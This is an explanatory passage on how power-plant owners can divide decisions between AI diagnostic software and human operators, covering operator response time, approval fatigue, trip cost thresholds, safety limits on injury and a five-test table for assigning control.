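Requiring an operator's approval can stop a bad action only if the operator can recognise that it is bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mostly about far larger risks, lists what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. An operator whose screen shows only "bearing failing, start standby pump?" has the authority but not the evidence. If the screen also showed the readings from both bearing sensors, the operator could check the diagnosis without relying on the software's explanation.

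*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is useful only if they can independently see what is happening in it. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. Requiring operators to approve every minor action can therefore weaken their review of the few actions that matter.

The request also has to come early enough. If the software trips the hot pump before asking whether to start the standby, the operator has little choice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a question asked after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

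Engineers can estimate how long an operator has from three numbers:

time available = (dangerous value − alarm setting) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, used this formula and a dynamic simulation to study a column that separates xylene at a chemical plant. In one case, the alarm sounded when gas leaving a compressor reached 80 °C, and the limit was 120 °C. The 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 recommended giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond if their response was to count as a layer of protection. Operators had much less time in all three simulated hazards. The boiler's hot bearing, with 15 minutes before its trip, would also fall short.

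According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some process companies assume that an operator's response to an alarm does not reduce risk at all, while others assume that it can reduce risk by a factor of up to 100.

Nuclear simulators provide some data on how time affects diagnosis. *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 23 licensed crews with an older statistical model. The study counted an error when a crew failed to reach the right decision in the time available.

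| Time available | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9.9% |
| 12 minutes | 5.5% |
| 20 minutes | 2.3% |
| 35 minutes | 0.05% |

The last figure, 0.05%, is much too precise for the data. One of 14 crews failed a task that allowed 35 minutes, so the estimate must come mostly from the older model and from adjustments for working conditions. A task's difficulty can also matter more than the time allowed. All seven crews failed one task that allowed four minutes, but none failed another with the same limit.

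Given a few minutes, an operator can sometimes catch a simple mistake, such as a recommendation to start a pump that technicians have taken apart. When a fault develops within seconds, the operator has no time to reconsider the diagnosis, so people have to decide on the response in advance and build it into fixed logic, as engineers did for turbine overspeed.

### When the fault is new

The best argument for keeping people in charge is that a fault may be new to the software. A model's good record comes mostly from common faults, and the fault that wrecks a turbine may not be one of them. People can also find information that the software does not receive, as the uneasy operator at Huntly did by calling an engineer. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel.

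People also fail in unfamiliar situations. All nine crews that attempted one task in the nuclear simulators failed, although they had 100 minutes. In Kim and colleagues' model, the chance of error with that much time is about 0.007% under normal conditions, so an average can reveal little about a difficult case. An owner therefore cannot assume that operators will solve problems that the software cannot.

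People can stop a machine without having diagnosed the fault, as the staff at Huntly did. Engineers can build a limited form of this caution into software, for example by preventing it from acting when two sensors disagree. But requiring software to hand over to operators whenever it is uncertain will not catch the faults it misidentifies with confidence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving AI agents autonomy only after they have proved reliable, and setting the level of human oversight by how risky and reversible an action is. In a power plant, software should have to prove reliable on each kind of fault before it is allowed to respond to that kind on its own.

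### When a trip is worth its cost

Tripping a unit on a diagnosis, before any protective limit has forced it to stop, is a choice between two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the fault is real. If the unit keeps running, the expected cost is p times the extra damage from an untreated fault. If it trips, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless trip. The unit should trip if

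p × cost of an untreated fault > (1 − p) × cost of a needless trip

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > cost of a needless trip / (cost of an untreated fault + cost of a needless trip)

If an untreated fault costs $20 million and a needless trip costs $0.5 million, tripping has the lower expected cost when the probability of a fault is above 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2.4%. If the grid is so short of power that a needless trip costs $10 million, that threshold rises to 10 / 30, or about 33%.

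| Chance that the fault is real | Cost of running on | Cost of tripping on a normal day | Cost of tripping in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 million | $0.495 million | $9.9 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $0.45 million | $9 million |
| 40% | $8 million | $0.3 million | $6 million |

For a turbine in the same condition, with a 10% chance of a real fault, tripping is the cheaper choice on a normal day, but keeping it running is cheaper during a shortage.

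The calculation assumes that a unit with a real fault will lose its output whether or not it trips now. If the faulty unit could keep running until the shortage ended, a trip would cost $10 million even if the fault were real. The unit should then trip only if p × $20 million exceeds $10 million, which raises the threshold to 50%. The decision therefore depends on how fast the fault is developing as well as how likely it is.

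A threshold of 2.4% also requires more accurate confidence estimates than most models provide. Even after calibration, the confidence of Wu's combined system differed from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. An error of that size near the threshold could make a needless trip look sensible.

Applying the rule mechanically can also lead to far too many trips. In the earlier detector example, only 4.5% of warnings were genuine. This is above the 2.4% threshold, so under the rule the unit should trip at every warning on a normal day, which would mean about seven needless trips a year for each machine. This happens because the rule compares tripping only with doing nothing. If the fault is developing over hours, a 15-minute check of a second sensor would eliminate many false warnings with almost no drawback. A runback may also reduce the danger while engineers investigate. The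 rule is most useful when no such option remains.

### What the plant's model may not know

The cost of a needless trip depends on conditions outside the plant. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains that generators with certain market obligations can face financial penalties if they fail to perform when power is scarce. If the lost output leads to load shedding, customers also bear costs that the plant's accounts do not include. A model that minimises only the owner's costs could therefore trip a unit too readily.

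To estimate the full consequences of a trip, the software would need data showing how much reserve the grid has, how long the shortage is likely to last, which other units are in trouble, and whether other plants using the same model are about to trip for the same reason. A live feed from the grid operator could provide the reserve and a forecast of the shortage, but probably not the condition of every other unit.

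The grid operator, in turn, can see the shortage but not the condition of the bearing. In a phone call, the plant operator can say how long the unit is likely to last at its current load and at half load, and the grid operator can say whether 20 minutes would be enough to start another plant.

### Why injury is not another cost

An owner could try to account for danger to people by adding a sum to the cost of an untreated fault. Suppose the fault could also kill a worker, and the owner adds $15 million, making $35 million in all. In the shortage, the threshold becomes 10 / 45, or about 22%. If the fault has a 20% chance of being real, under the rule the turbine would keep running, with workers nearby, because power is expensive that evening.

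A larger sum would lower the threshold, but a high enough power price could still outweigh it. The people at risk are also not the ones who save the money. A better method is to set a limit on danger to people first, reject any action that would exceed it, and compare costs only among the remaining actions. For example, the owner might allow a unit with a suspected blade fault to keep running only if staff leave the turbine hall.

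A needless trip can also endanger people, because a power cut during a heatwave may stop medical equipment or air conditioning. This risk is a strong reason to involve the grid operator, which may be able to find other generation or disconnect customers in a controlled way, but a much weaker reason to keep staff beside a machine that may break apart.

### Five tests for each decision

An owner can decide who should control an action by asking five things about it:

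- How much time is there before the damage occurs?
- Can someone reverse the action?
- What is the worst consequence of a mistake?
- How much evidence is there that the software handles this particular fault?
- How far could the effects spread beyond the plant?

The table applies these tests to five decisions at a plant like the one in the boiler example. The answers come from reasoning rather than an existing standard, so an owner with different equipment might reach different ones.

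| Decision | Time available | Reversible? | Worst consequence | Evidence | Effect beyond the plant | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence a nuisance alarm | Hours | Yes | Operators miss a real fault | Plentiful, from alarm records | Usually none | Software, from a list that engineers approve |
| Start a standby pump | Minutes | Yes | Damage to the pump | Good, from routine pump changes | None | Software, within fixed limits |
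| Run the unit back | Minutes | Mostly | A unit trip | Moderate, largely from simulators | Small normally, large in a shortage | Software normally, the operator in a shortage |
| Trip on a diagnosis during a shortage | Minutes to hours | No | A wrecked turbine or load shedding | Little | Large | The operator, after calling the grid operator |
| Restart after a trip, or bypass a protection | Usually hours | Not once damage occurs | Injury or a wrecked turbine | Little | Power returns later | The operator and a second authorised person |

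An owner should not combine the answers into a score, because one bad answer can rule out automatic action. A short time limit makes human approval less useful, but it does not make the software more reliable. If a fault leaves ten seconds to respond and the evidence for the software is poor, engineers should look for a measurement that fixed logic can act on.

Silencing an alarm can make an accident more likely. If a plant's risk analysis assumes that an operator's response to an alarm makes an accident ten times less likely, hiding that alarm removes that reduction. The approved list should therefore exclude every alarm that the analysis relies on. If any other alarm chatters, the software might silence it for an hour, show the operator that it has done so, and restore the alarm if a related reading changes.

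Starting the standby pump is the best candidate for automatic action. A mistaken start wastes some power and adds wear, and an operator can stop the pump. Asking for approval would take time and attention that the operator may need for something else.

A runback is harder to assign to either the software or the operators because its effect depends on the state of the grid. The software could order one by itself on a normal day but need approval whenever the grid operator has declared a shortage. The existing runback that follows a pump trip should stay automatic in both cases, because without it the boiler could run short of water.

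Every request for approval needs a default in case nobody answers. For the hot bearing, the software can wait, since the bearing trip and the fixed runback still protect the plant. If waiting would be dangerous, the action should not depend on approval.

During a shortage, the operator should decide whether to trip the unit on a diagnosis, but not whether the protection system trips it. An overspeeding turbine has to trip however much the grid needs its output. The operator decides only before a protective limit is reached, when the unit may still have hours to run and the diagnosis could be wrong. The software can help by estimating how long the machine will last under each option.

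Operators should keep the decision to restart a unit, because it usually allows the most time for human judgment. At Huntly, staff restarted unit 2 with its vibration raised but below the alarm limits, and software that followed the same limits would also have restarted it. Software can still run the start-up sequence, as at Huaneng's gas-fired station, but people should first establish why the unit tripped and whether it is fit to run. Commercial pressure to restart is strongest during a shortage, which is a good reason to require a second person's agreement.

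The decision to bypass a protection most clearly belongs with people, because the other automatic actions in the table are acceptable only while the protection works. The software should be technically unable to bypass a protection. Technicians sometimes need a bypass to test a sensor, and until they remove it, the software should return to advisory mode for any action that depends on that protection.
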